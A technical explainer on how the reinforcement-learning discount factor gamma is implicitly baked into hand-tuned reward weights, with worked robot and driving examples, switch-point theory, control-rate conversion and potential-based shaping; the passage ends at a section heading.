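# The discount factor as a hidden part of hand-designed reward functions

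## What is the discount factor, and why call it hidden in a reward function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behavior by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. The discount factor, gamma (γ), is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts relative to a reward now. At γ = 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its remaining weight with each step of delay, and at γ = 1 it loses none. Gamma and the rewards are formally separate parts of a problem, but engineers who write a reward by hand usually adjust its numbers while training at one particular gamma, so the final numbers suit that gamma. Using the same reward with another gamma may therefore pose a different problem, even though the reward itself hasn't changed.

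### The parts of the problem

Take a simulated two-legged robot that has to walk to a door. Its controller is the agent. Ten times a second the agent receives the state (joint angles, speeds, the height of the torso, the distance to the door) and picks an action, which here means a set of motor torques. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state. Following a policy from some starting position produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions up to the end of the attempt. At every step the reward function gives the agent one number. Suppose the designer has written:

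r = v − 0.1e − 50f + 20g

Here v is forward speed in meters per second and e is a measure of motor effort. The term f is 1 on the step where the robot falls and 0 otherwise, and g is defined the same way for reaching the door. Either event ends the attempt. Speed and effort are per-step terms, which the agent receives at every step, while the fall penalty and the door bonus are one-off terms. The designer has to choose the weights 1, 0.1, 50 and 20, because physics does not determine them.

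The learning algorithm looks for a policy with a high return, which is the discounted sum of rewards over a trajectory:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. Gamma therefore affects every comparison between policies. A fall 100 steps (ten seconds) ahead lowers this robot's return by about 18 points at γ = 0.99, since 50 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18. At γ = 0.9, the same fall lowers it by about a thousandth of a point.

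In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues define a Markov decision process (MDP) by six items: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the distribution of starting states, the reward function and the discount factor, gamma. To study how people design rewards, they leave out the last two and ask participants to supply them.

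### What gamma does, in steps and in seconds

The usual reason for discounting is mathematical. If a task never ends, an undiscounted sum of rewards can grow without limit, and two policies with infinite returns are hard to compare. With γ below 1 and no reward larger than R, the return cannot exceed R/(1 − γ). *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) calls this a simple and elegant way to bound the value of an endless task, but warns readers to check whether discounting is appropriate at all. Alternatives include fixing the number of steps in advance or maximizing the average reward per step. The robot's walk ends when it reaches the door or falls, so keeping the return finite is a weak reason to discount it, though people often discount such tasks anyway.

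*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) calls the mathematical reason unsatisfactory because it gives no guidance on which gamma to pick, and offers a physical reading instead. In this reading, rewards are not discounted, but the process has a chance of 1 − γ of stopping at every step, whatever the agent does. The probability that it is still running at step k is γ^k, the same weight that discounting puts on the reward at step k. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the robot would have an average of ten seconds left to run. Long-lived engineering systems would therefore need a gamma extremely close to 1.

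Most authors call the average lifetime in that picture, 1/(1 − γ) steps, the effective horizon. It is a rule of thumb, and rewards beyond it still count. When gamma is near 1, a reward that far ahead keeps about 37% of its weight. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of reinforcement learning, uses a more exact definition from Lattimore and Hutter, in which the horizon is the look-ahead that covers all but a chosen small share ε of the available return. For ordinary discounting and ε = 10%, this is the number of steps k at which γ^k has dropped to 0.1.

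Steps mean little to someone watching a robot, however. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, a lecture on reward design, recommends converting gamma into time. The number of steps until a reward keeps only 10% of its value is log(0.1)/log(γ), and multiplying by the length of a step gives seconds. At 100 milliseconds per step, a common choice in autonomous driving and the one assumed for the robot, the figures are these:

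| γ | 1/(1 − γ) | 10% of value left | 1% left | 0.1% left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps, 1 s | 2.2 s | 4.4 s | 6.6 s |
| 0.99 | 100 steps, 10 s | 23 s | 46 s | 69 s |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps, 100 s | 230 s | 460 s | 690 s |

Each tenfold cut in 1 − γ lengthens the horizon about tenfold. Although the three values of γ are close, the agent's horizon ranges from a couple of seconds to minutes. Knox points out that even at γ = 0.99, events a minute away probably have a negligible effect on the agent's value estimates.

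A horizon too short for the task can change behavior abruptly. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that counts only reward with one that also values the information its actions bring. Two of the test problems, Diagnosis and Bandit, require several observations before the agent commits to a decision. At γ = 0.9, the planners behaved identically, making about six observations on Diagnosis and two on Bandit. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking planner succeeded more often than the reward-only planner, by 7 percentage points on Diagnosis and 22 on Bandit, matching the result with no discounting. Nearly all of the change occurred between γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99. On a third problem, with a single observation action, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ, so the discount factor mattered only when useful information was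 several steps away.

### Two discounts under one symbol

In practice, gamma has two roles, and its value can differ between them. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation discount from the planning discount. The evaluation discount is part of the problem. It helps define how good a policy is, and the algorithm must not change it. The planning discount is a parameter that someone gives the algorithm. It affects which policy the algorithm produces and may be lower than the evaluation discount, but the policy is still judged by the evaluation discount.

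Suppose the robot's owner cares only whether it reaches the door without falling, however long that takes. The number of safe arrivals is then the task metric, the measure of success that somebody wants to improve. A reasonable evaluation discount is 1, since delay does not matter. The engineer may still train with a discount of 0.99. According to Knox, a lower discount in the algorithm makes learning more stable but widens the gap between what the algorithm optimizes and the objective of the task. In the deep-learning papers Knox had seen, the training discount was never above 0.999 and was usually 0.99 or lower.

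The names vary by author. Jiang and colleagues call the planning discount the "guidance" discount factor, and *POMRL* (2022), on learning to plan across related tasks, uses their pair of terms. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the same distinction to whole environments. Its evaluation environment has the true dynamics and the true gamma, while its planning environment has a learned model and a gamma no larger than the true one. Knox distinguishes a problem-side discount from an algorithmic one. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) mentions only a discount factor for the learning objective, and lists choosing it among the non-trivial decisions in formulating a real-world problem.

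When a publication gives a single γ, readers have to work out whether it belongs to the problem or to the learning algorithm, and researchers disagree about how to read it. Booth and colleagues observe that γ is formally a parameter of the environment, but people typically choose it to give the algorithm a workable horizon, so one can equally call it a setting of the learner. They recommend defining both γ and the reward function twice, once for the true problem and once for the algorithm.

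### How designers arrive at the numbers

Few designers derive their weights from first principles. Knox describes the normal procedure as a loop in which the designer drafts a problem, including a reward function, picks a learning algorithm and trains a policy. If the policy looks wrong, the designer revises the problem, especially the reward function, and trains again.

Suppose the designer of the walking robot starts with a fall penalty of 20 and trains at γ = 0.99. The robot lunges forward and topples, so the designer raises the penalty to 100. Now the robot stands still, so the designer lowers the penalty to 50 and gets a decent walk. The designer settled on 50 because it worked with this algorithm at this γ. A designer who tuned the penalty the same way at γ = 0.9, where a fall ten seconds away barely affects the return, would have had no reason to stop at 50.

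Nearly all the designers whom researchers have sampled work this way. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, and 22 of them (92%) had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to driving and sought details from the researchers behind ten of them. Researchers behind eight publications described their design process, and all eight had used some version of the same one. They wrote the reward as a weighted sum, then changed the weights or the terms by hand until the algorithm learned a satisfying policy. Both samples are small and neither is random, but the results make it unlikely that a large group of designers works some other way.

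Direct observation supports the self-reports. Booth and colleagues gave 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning an hour to design an agent for a small grid game, in which the agent must quench its thirst before it can eat. Participants tried 4.1 different reward functions on average, and 93% tried at least two. Most (83%) set the numbers by ranking how good each situation is in itself, while only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time, which is the part of the calculation that gamma affects. One participant gave a positive reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, reasoning that this was better than being thirsty. The optimal policy for the finished reward function was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

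It is less certain how often designers adjust gamma along with the weights. Knox and colleagues' summaries of the eight driving accounts describe tuning weights and terms but don't mention gamma. The survey of 24 practitioners suggests that habits are more mixed. When an agent's performance stalled, 13 had changed the reward and 11 had changed the algorithm or one of its settings, with some doing both. Even designers who change gamma during the search settle on one value, and they last test the final weights at that value.

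Knox and colleagues object to the procedure on principle because they think designers should not adjust a problem statement to favor one candidate solution. They make exceptions for designers who tune separately declared training hints and for designers whose understanding of the task changed after they watched the agent. They also worry that a tuned reward may work in the setting where the designer tested it but have unknown effects elsewhere. Booth and colleagues later confirmed by experiment that rewards that do well at one gamma can do badly at another.

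### What publications leave out

Knox and colleagues found that designers seldom report gamma and the length of a step alongside the reward function, which hides the dependence. Of the ten driving papers they studied closely, only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, termination conditions and step duration, and they had to ask the authors about the other nine. In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, the journal version of the same study, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) mark with a dagger each detail that they learned at least partly through correspondence, including seven of the ten discount factors. Correspondence did not settle the value of gamma for the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, because its first author only suspected that it had been 0.99, the typical value for the algorithm used.

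Eight of the ten papers used 0.99, one used 0.9 and one did not discount. That looks like a convention more than ten separate decisions. The steps, however, range from 33 milliseconds to 2 seconds, and converting each pair into time, with the formula from Knox's lecture, shows how little the shared 0.99 has in common:

| Driving task | Step | γ | 10% of value left after |
|---|---|---|---|
| City driving guided by imitation | 100 ms | 0.9 | 2.2 s |
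| Racing video game | 33 ms | 0.99 | 7.6 s |
| City driving, original CARLA paper | 100 ms (inferred) | 0.99 (suspected) | 23 s |
| City driving from camera images | 100 ms | 0.99 | 23 s |
| Intersections with blocked views | 200 ms | 0.99 | 46 s |
| Roundabout | 400 ms | 0.99 | 92 s |
| City driving with a separate motion planner | 1 s on average | 0.99 | 3.8 min |
| Lane changes at a desired speed | 2 s | 0.99 | 7.6 min |
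| Driving through a crowd | 100 ms | 1 | never |
| Highway driving | unknown | 0.99 | unknown |

Among the papers that share γ = 0.99, the span varies about sixtyfold. Nobody can compute it for the highway paper, because the first author did not know how long a simulator frame lasted in simulated seconds. The only paper with a complete description used γ = 0.9, which was the most unusual discount in the set and one of the few that a reader could look up.

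Without gamma, a reader can't tell how much the timing of a crossing matters in the intersection task. The reward is −0.01 at every step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues scored such rewards without discounting because the specification of a task with a definite end normally has no discount, although nearly all of the papers discounted to help the algorithm learn. Scored this way, the +1 counts in full whenever the crossing happens. If the algorithm discounts by 0.99 at every 200-millisecond step, the +1 is worth 0.82 at the start for a crossing after 4 seconds, and 0.05 for one just before the 60-second limit.

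These ten papers date from 2017 to 2020 and all come from driving research, so they cannot show how researchers in other fields report their rewards, or how driving researchers do so today. Knox and colleagues conjecture that papers that omit such details also tend to have worse-designed rewards, but they had no broader sample to test this on.

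## How can the same reward ask for different behavior at a different discount?

Leaving gamma out of a publication would do no harm if the same policy were optimal at every gamma. Knox has a small counterexample. An agent in state s can take either of two loops, and each loop returns to s after two steps. The left loop pays 1 on its first step and nothing on its second. The right loop pays nothing on its first step and 2 on its second. Repeating one loop forever gives these returns:

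left: 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

right: 2γ + 2γ³ + 2γ⁵ + … = 2γ/(1 − γ²)

The two values have the same denominator, so the right loop is better when 2γ is greater than 1, which means when γ is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the left loop is better. At γ = 0.4, the left loop is worth 1.19 and the right loop 0.95. At γ = 0.9, they are worth 5.3 and 9.5.

Gamma can change which policies are optimal because it changes the sizes of rewards relative to one another, according to when they arrive. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number preserves those relative sizes and leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Knox also argues that gamma has to matter in general, because if it never affected which policies are optimal, everybody would set it to 0 and pick actions by their immediate reward.

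### Switch points

A switch point is a value of gamma at which the optimal policy for a fixed reward changes. The two-loop example has one. A problem with finitely many states and actions can have many switch points, but only finitely many. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) give the algebraic reason in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*.

For any discount factor γ, some optimal policy takes one fixed action in each state, so we only need to compare policies of that kind. For each such policy, let v be the list of expected returns from each state, r the list of expected immediate rewards, and P the table of transition probabilities. The return from a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the return from wherever the agent lands, so v = r + γPv. Solving these linear equations gives each entry of v as a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two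 policies' returns from a state is also such a ratio, so unless it is zero for every γ, it is zero at only finitely many values of γ. There are finitely many policies (1,024 for ten states with two actions each), so their ranking can change at only finitely many values of γ. Pitera and Stettner (2026) state in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* that the range of γ from 0 to 1 splits into a finite number of segments, each with its own optimal policy.

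Above the last switch point, raising gamma no longer changes the optimal policy. In *Discrete Dynamic Programming*, Blackwell (1962) studied problems without discounting by treating a discount of 1 as the limit of smaller ones. A policy that stays optimal for every gamma close enough to 1 is now called Blackwell optimal. Such a policy also earns the highest possible average reward per step over the long run. As Grand-Clément and Petrik point out, that average ignores anything the agent collects in a finite time. At such a high gamma, then, a goal bonus or a fall penalty can only break ties between policies whose long-run averages are equal. Raising gamma to make the agent care more about a distant goal may therefore make it care less.

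Below that point, the optimal policy can change as gamma rises and then change back. In one of Grand-Clément and Petrik's examples, the agent makes a single choice between two options. The first gives a reward of 1 immediately. The second gives nothing immediately, 6 a step later and −8 a step after that, for a return of 6γ − 8γ². The first option is best below γ = 0.25, the second between 0.25 and 0.5, and the first again above 0.5. Anyone who tested this reward at 0.2 and 0.9 would see the same behavior and might wrongly conclude that gamma makes no difference.

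The example has a third option, whose return is 1 at γ = 0.75 and lower at every other discount factor. An algorithm may therefore choose the third option at exactly 0.75, even though the first is optimal from 0.5 upward. To account for such ties, Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the value above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal. In this example, it is 0.75.

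They also prove that, as the discount factor changes, two policies can take turns being the better one any number of times, at switch points chosen in advance. One policy always has a return of 1, and the other policy's rewards are the coefficients of a polynomial that equals 1 at each switch point. For switch points at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and a first reward of 0.9, the remaining rewards are about 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. The construction is rather artificial. Between 0.2 and 0.8 the two returns differ by less than half a percent, and an algorithm that estimates returns from samples could easily miss the difference.

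Hand-written rewards usually alternate less. Subtracting one finite stream of rewards from another, step by step, gives the coefficients of a polynomial in the discount factor. By Descartes' rule, this polynomial has no more positive roots than its coefficients have changes of sign, so counting those changes limits how many times the preferred stream can switch as the discount factor varies. Weighing a steady gain now against a single large loss later involves one change of sign, so there is at most one switch point.

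### How close to 1 the last switch point can lie

Picking a gamma above the last switch point would avoid the issue, and for small problems mathematicians can now calculate how high is enough. Their guarantees have improved quickly. For a problem with ten states, deterministic moves, and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, Grand-Clément and Petrik's 2023 formula guarantees a Blackwell-optimal policy only if gamma is within about 10⁻¹⁵⁴ of 1. The formula in *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) widens this margin to about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Under the formula in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026), a gamma of 0.9995 is enough.

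Allamigeon and colleagues gained so much by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which leads to simpler polynomials. They state the result for the interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is close to 1 − γ when gamma is near 1. With n states, whole-number rewards no larger than W in size, and transition probabilities that are all multiples of 1/M, the last switch point has an interest rate of at least

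1 / (4 · W · Mⁿ⁻¹ · C)

where C is the number of ways to choose half of n + 1 items, rounding down. The factor Mⁿ⁻¹ does the damage once chance enters. If the ten-state problem includes coin flips (M = 2), the safe gamma moves from 0.9995 to within about a millionth of 1.

In some problems, the best behavior changes only when the discount factor is very close to 1. Allamigeon and colleagues construct one with a chain of n states. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or take a penalty to try the chain. Each link succeeds with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. An agent that gets through all n − 1 links receives a reward of 1 per step forever. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success times the value of that endless reward, roughly 1/(1 − γ), exceeds the penalty. With ten states, M = 2 and a penalty of 1, the best choice switches at γ ≈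 0.998. With M = 10, it switches within a billionth of 1.

Algorithms also get slower as gamma rises. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the standard bounds for computing an optimal policy grow like 1/(1 − γ) when the rewards and probabilities are known, and like 1/(1 − γ)³ for some methods that learn from samples. Raising gamma from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the first bound by about ten and the second by about a thousand.

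These results don't carry over directly to a walking robot, because its joint angles and speeds vary continuously. Pitera and Stettner note that Blackwell-optimal policies may not exist when there are infinitely many states, unless the process mixes its states well enough. The proof that there are finitely many switch points also requires an agent that maximizes an expected sum. If the objective also penalizes risk, the best discounted policy usually changes over time, and the proof no longer holds. Robot designers therefore can't rely on a last switch point and have to check how gamma affects the particular reward terms they wrote.

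### Gamma as a hidden weight

The fee and the endless prize in the chain are a one-off term and a per-step term, and most hand-written rewards mix the two kinds. A one-off term that falls due now is worth its face value at every gamma. A term that pays 1 per step for T steps is worth (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which approaches 1/(1 − γ) as T grows:

| Term pays 1 per step for | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
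|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| 100 steps | 10 | 63 | 95 |
| 1,000 steps | 10 | 100 | 632 |
| ever | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |

Raising gamma from 0.99 to 0.999 makes a reward term that recurs at every step forever count ten times as much relative to an immediate one-off term. An engineer who kept gamma at 0.99 and multiplied every per-step weight by ten would have changed that balance just as much, and would surely have called the result a new reward function. Tenfold is the extreme case. The same change in gamma increases the total value of a term that lasts 100 steps by about 50%, and of one that lasts ten steps by about 4%. The effect is therefore fairly small in short episodes and approaches its maximum in tasks that run for many times the effective horizon.

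The walking robot from earlier earned v − 0.1e per step and lost 50 for a fall. Suppose there is no door, so the robot walks until it falls, and ordinary walking earns 0.8 per step. If it falls, it loses 50 plus the discounted reward it would have earned by continuing to walk. At γ = 0.9 that future reward is 8, so the written penalty makes up 86% of the total loss. At γ = 0.99 the future reward is 80 and the penalty's share drops to 38%. At γ = 0.999 the share is 6%, and the designer could delete the fall penalty with almost no effect.

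The balance also affects the choice of gait. Suppose a fast gait gets a reward of 1.5 per step with a 1% chance of falling at each step, and a careful gait gets 0.8 with a 0.1% chance. If c is the per-step reward and p is the chance of falling, the return is (c − 50p)/(1 − γ(1 − p)). At γ = 0.9, the return is 9.2 for the fast gait and 7.4 for the careful one. At γ = 0.99, the returns are 50 and 68. With the same reward weights, the optimal robot runs and falls about every ten seconds when γ is below about 0.975, and walks carefully when γ is above it. The same argument applies to every term in the reward, including the hints known as shaping terms.

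### Three ways to go wrong

Knox notes that adding the same constant to every reward is harmless when all trajectories from a given state have the same length. Typical tasks with a goal or a failure state lack this property because the agent can affect how long the attempt lasts. In these tasks, a positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the attempt, and a negative one penalizes it for doing so. The discount factor, gamma, determines the total size of that reward or penalty.

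Suppose a designer gives an agent a reward of 1 for every step until it reaches a goal, perhaps for staying upright, and 50 on arrival. An agent next to the goal can collect the 50 now or stay away forever and collect a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.97 staying away is worth about 33, so the optimal policy is to finish. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 100, so the optimal policy is to loiter in a positive circuit, a loop of behavior with net positive reward. The switch point is where 1/(1 − γ) equals 50, at γ = 0.98. Starting farther away doesn't change it, because the agent collects the same per-step rewards on the way and then has the same choice. For a per-step reward c and a bonus B, the switch point is γ = 1 − c/B. With a per-step reward of 1, the bonus would have to exceed 1,000 at γ = 0.999, and with no discounting no finite bonus is large enough.

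Per-step bonuses like this are common in rewards for walking robots. DRLoco's *Configuration and Hyperparameters*, the guide to a code base for training simulated walkers, reports that a bonus for staying alive, set at about 20% of the maximum reward per step, made robust walking much quicker to learn. The bonus doesn't cause loitering as long as the task is simply to keep walking, but it would if someone added a destination and left the bonus in.

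Time limits usually don't remove the incentive to wait, even though most training runs cut an attempt off after a while. When an attempt stops for any reason other than success or failure, Knox advises adding the discounted estimated value of the final state, as if the task had continued. This is sound practice, because a time limit that exists only for convenience should not affect the policy, but it also means that waiting keeps its full value of 1/(1 − γ).

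A charge per step, the usual way to ask for speed, invites the opposite failure. Let a car lose 1 per step, gain 100 at a goal 200 steps away, and lose 50 in a crash, which ends the drive. Driving on to the goal is worth

−(1 − γ²⁰⁰)/(1 − γ) + 100γ²⁰⁰

At γ = 0.98 this comes to −47.4, a little better than the −50 for crashing at once. At γ = 0.99 it comes to −73.2, so the optimal policy is to crash. The optimal policy switches at about γ = 0.981. At 0.98 the goal adds less than 2 points, so it has very little to do with the good behavior. The car drives on because discounting keeps the sum of all future step penalties below 50.

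Without discounting, the drive loses 200 and gains 100, for a total of −100, which is worse than crashing. The mistake was therefore in the reward from the start, and a low gamma hid it. The designer could also miss it at 0.99 by testing only on short routes, since at that gamma crashing scores higher only when the goal is more than about 138 steps away.

A low γ typically fails by making the agent short-sighted. A fall penalty of 100 that lies fifty steps ahead lowers the return by about 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and by about 60 at γ = 0.99. If reckless running earns an extra 1 per step during those fifty steps, it adds 9.9 to the return at γ = 0.9 and 39 at γ = 0.99. Reckless running therefore gives the higher return at γ = 0.9 but not at 0.99, and the preference switches just under 0.976. The harm depends on how late the agent can still prevent the fall. Ten steps before the fall, the penalty lowers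 the return by 35 even at γ = 0.9, so the short horizon is harmful only if the fall is unavoidable by then.

A designer who had to keep the discount factor at 0.9 could restore the balance by raising the penalty to nearly 12,000, so that it would weigh 60 when discounted over fifty steps. If someone then reused the reward at 0.99, the penalty would weigh about 7,000 at the same distance, and the robot would have a strong incentive to stand still.

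The three cases react differently to the same change in gamma:

| γ | Staying away from the goal (finishing = 50) | Driving on to the goal (crashing = −50) | Fall penalty of 100, fifty steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | −10 | −0.5 |
| 0.98 | 50 | −47 | −36 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −73 | −60 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | −99 | −95 |

Raising gamma from 0.9 to 0.99 fixes the short-sightedness but causes both of the other failures. To avoid all three, an engineer whose reward contains all three ingredients would have to keep gamma between about 0.976 and 0.98. A small change in the weights can eliminate this range. If the goal bonus is 40 instead of 50, loitering starts at a gamma of 0.975, which is still too low to fix the short-sightedness, so no value of gamma avoids all three failures.

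### A new control rate is a new discount

Gamma applies per step, so an engineer can change the effective discount without changing gamma by making the robot act more often. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 2 seconds at 50 decisions per second (50 Hz) and half a second at 200 Hz.

*Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) derives the correct way to convert the discount and reward when the step length changes. In a continuous-time task, let gamma be the discount per second and let the reward be a rate per second. For steps of δt seconds, the discount per step is then γ^δt, and the reward per step is the rate times δt. With both adjustments, the value of a policy approaches a fixed limit as the steps shrink, given reasonably smooth dynamics. If the discount per step stays constant instead, the agent's horizon in seconds shrinks toward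 zero.

In the example, a discount of 0.99 per step at 50 Hz is about 0.605 per second. The matching value at 200 Hz is 0.99 to the power 1/4, or about 0.9975, which again gives an effective horizon of 2 seconds, now 400 steps. Each per-step reward has to be cut to a quarter of its value, since the robot now collects it four times as often. One-off terms, such as the one for a fall, should stay the same because the event still happens only once. Tallec and colleagues' formula is for rates and doesn't cover these terms.

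It is easy to make only part of the conversion. Here is what happens to a reward of 1 per step for walking and −50 for a fall:

| Rate and adjustment | Endless walking | Fall now | Weight kept by a reward 1 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz, original | 100 | −50 | 61% |
| 200 Hz, nothing adjusted | 100 | −50 | 13% |
| 200 Hz, gamma only | 399 | −50 | 61% |
| 200 Hz, gamma and per-step reward | 100 | −50 | 61% |
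| 200 Hz, gamma and every term, fall included | 100 | −12.5 | 61% |

Only the fourth row restores the original problem. In the third and fifth, walking counts four times as much relative to a fall as the designer intended. These two rows describe the same problem, because the fifth is the third with every reward divided by four.

DRLoco's guide describes gamma as crucial for stable walking and highly dependent on the control frequency. At 200 Hz, it found that 0.995 worked best, which gives a horizon of 200 control steps, or one second. That is close to the duration of a full gait cycle of two footsteps, but the guide doesn't report a systematic comparison, so the match may be a coincidence. At 50 Hz, the same one-second horizon would need a gamma of 0.98, and someone who copied 0.995 would get a horizon of four seconds.

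A correct conversion keeps the task the same but does not guarantee that an algorithm can still learn it. Tallec and colleagues found that two standard methods, deep Q-learning and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), collapse at small time steps even with a properly scaled gamma. Both methods estimate how good each action is and pick the best. An action that lasts only a few milliseconds hardly affects the return, so as the time step shrinks, the differences between actions become smaller than the estimation errors. A drop in performance after a change of control rate can therefore come from a changed task or from the learning algorithm, and converting gamma and the rewards first rules out a changed task.

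### The defaults in legged-robot code

Current training code for legged robots makes part of this conversion automatically. By default, the open-source framework *mjlab* (Zakka, Liao and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each reward term by the duration of a step. According to its *Rewards* guide, this is meant to make an episode's total reward independent of the control rate, so that a task has the same expected total at 50 Hz and at 200 Hz. Another framework, LeggedGym-Ex, similarly multiplies every non-zero weight by the step duration, according to its guide *Developing Custom Reward Functions*.

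The equal totals are undiscounted sums, but the agent maximizes a discounted one. With γ fixed at 0.99, a term that pays 1 per second forever is worth 2 at 50 Hz and 0.5 at 200 Hz. Multiplying every term by the same factor does not change the optimal policies, so the default makes training logs comparable but does not keep the behavior the same when the control rate changes. For that, someone has to convert γ too, and mjlab's guide to rewards does not mention γ.

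A designer who converts gamma for a new step rate may also need to change the weights of one-off terms. One of mjlab's built-in terms equals 1 on the step where an attempt ends in failure, and mjlab by default multiplies it by the step duration, like any other term. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces a reward function with this kind of term for a humanoid robot named H1. The function comes from Isaac Lab, the framework whose programming interface mjlab adopted. Its penalty for a failed attempt has a weight of −200, and its two terms for following the commanded velocity have weights of 1 each. Under mjlab's default, the penalty would be −4 at 50 Hz and −1 at 200 Hz. A designer who moves from 50 Hz to 200 Hz and converts gamma would have to change the weight to −800 to keep the penalty at −4.

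In the H1 reward, gamma also determines how the value of perfect tracking compares with the penalty. Each velocity term reaches at most 1, so perfect tracking earns 2 per step before any scaling. Perfect tracking forever is worth 200 at γ = 0.99, equal in size to the penalty, but 20 at γ = 0.9 and 2,000 at γ = 0.999.

Designers have to look for gamma outside the reward function. Isaac Lab's *Source code for isaaclab_rl.rsl_rl.rl_cfg* lists it among the learning algorithm's settings, next to the learning rate. It has no default, so each task's author must supply a value. mjlab likewise keeps the algorithm's settings in a training configuration and the reward scaling in the environment configuration. This division makes sense if gamma is a property of the learner, but it lets an engineer change the control rate and every reward weight without seeing the value of gamma, which determines how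 rewards add up over time.

mjlab's *Training with RSL-RL* describes how the software reports time-outs separately from real endings, so that the learning library can add the estimated value of continuing after a time-out. Loitering therefore keeps its full value there. LeggedGym-Ex's *legged robot config* lists a setting, on by default, for using only positive rewards. If no step can have a negative total, the agent can't avoid a net penalty by ending an attempt early, so it has no motive to crash deliberately at any gamma. The setting doesn't prevent loitering, because every extra step then gives a reward of zero or more.

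## Does "safe" reward shaping stay safe when the discount changes?

Reward shaping means adding rewards that guide learning but do not measure success, such as a reward for every step toward a goal. Careless shaping creates positive circuits, which are loops an agent can repeat to gain reward, much as per-step rewards do when they make an agent loiter. One kind, potential-based shaping, is proven to leave the optimal policy unchanged, but only if the gamma in its formula equals the learner's. An engineer who changes the learner's gamma without changing the one in the shaping formula loses this guarantee.

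### The bicycle that rode in circles

In the best-known failure of shaping, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, since it earned a reward during half of each lap and received no penalty during the rest.

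In Klassen's example, every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, enough round trips earn more than reaching any goal. With discounting, going back and forth forever is worth about 51 at γ = 0.99, which is less than reaching a goal a few moves away, but about 500 at γ = 0.999, which is more.

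In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) found the same failure on small grid mazes. They rewarded an agent whenever its straight-line distance to the goal shrank, with no penalty when it grew. None of the 20 runs learned the task. A round trip between two neighboring cells takes six actions, including turns, and they calculate that repeating it forever is worth about 2.0 at γ = 0.99, roughly as much as reaching the goal. By the same formula, it would be worth 0.25 at γ = 0.9 and 20 at γ = 0.999.

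### Why a potential removes the circuit

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. Their remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be minus the distance to the goal. On each move from s to the next state s′, the designer adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that every optimal policy with this addition is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The shortest proof adds up the shaping over a trajectory, discounting as the learner does:

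(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) remains. No action can affect the starting potential Φ(s₀). If the task never ends, γ is below 1, and the potential is bounded, then γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. Every policy's return from s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and their ranking stays the same.

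The agent can no longer gain extra reward by going in a circle, because it loses on leaving each state what it gained on entering it. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that no other form of shaping carries the guarantee when the designer knows nothing about the task's dynamics and rewards.

### The potential where an attempt ends

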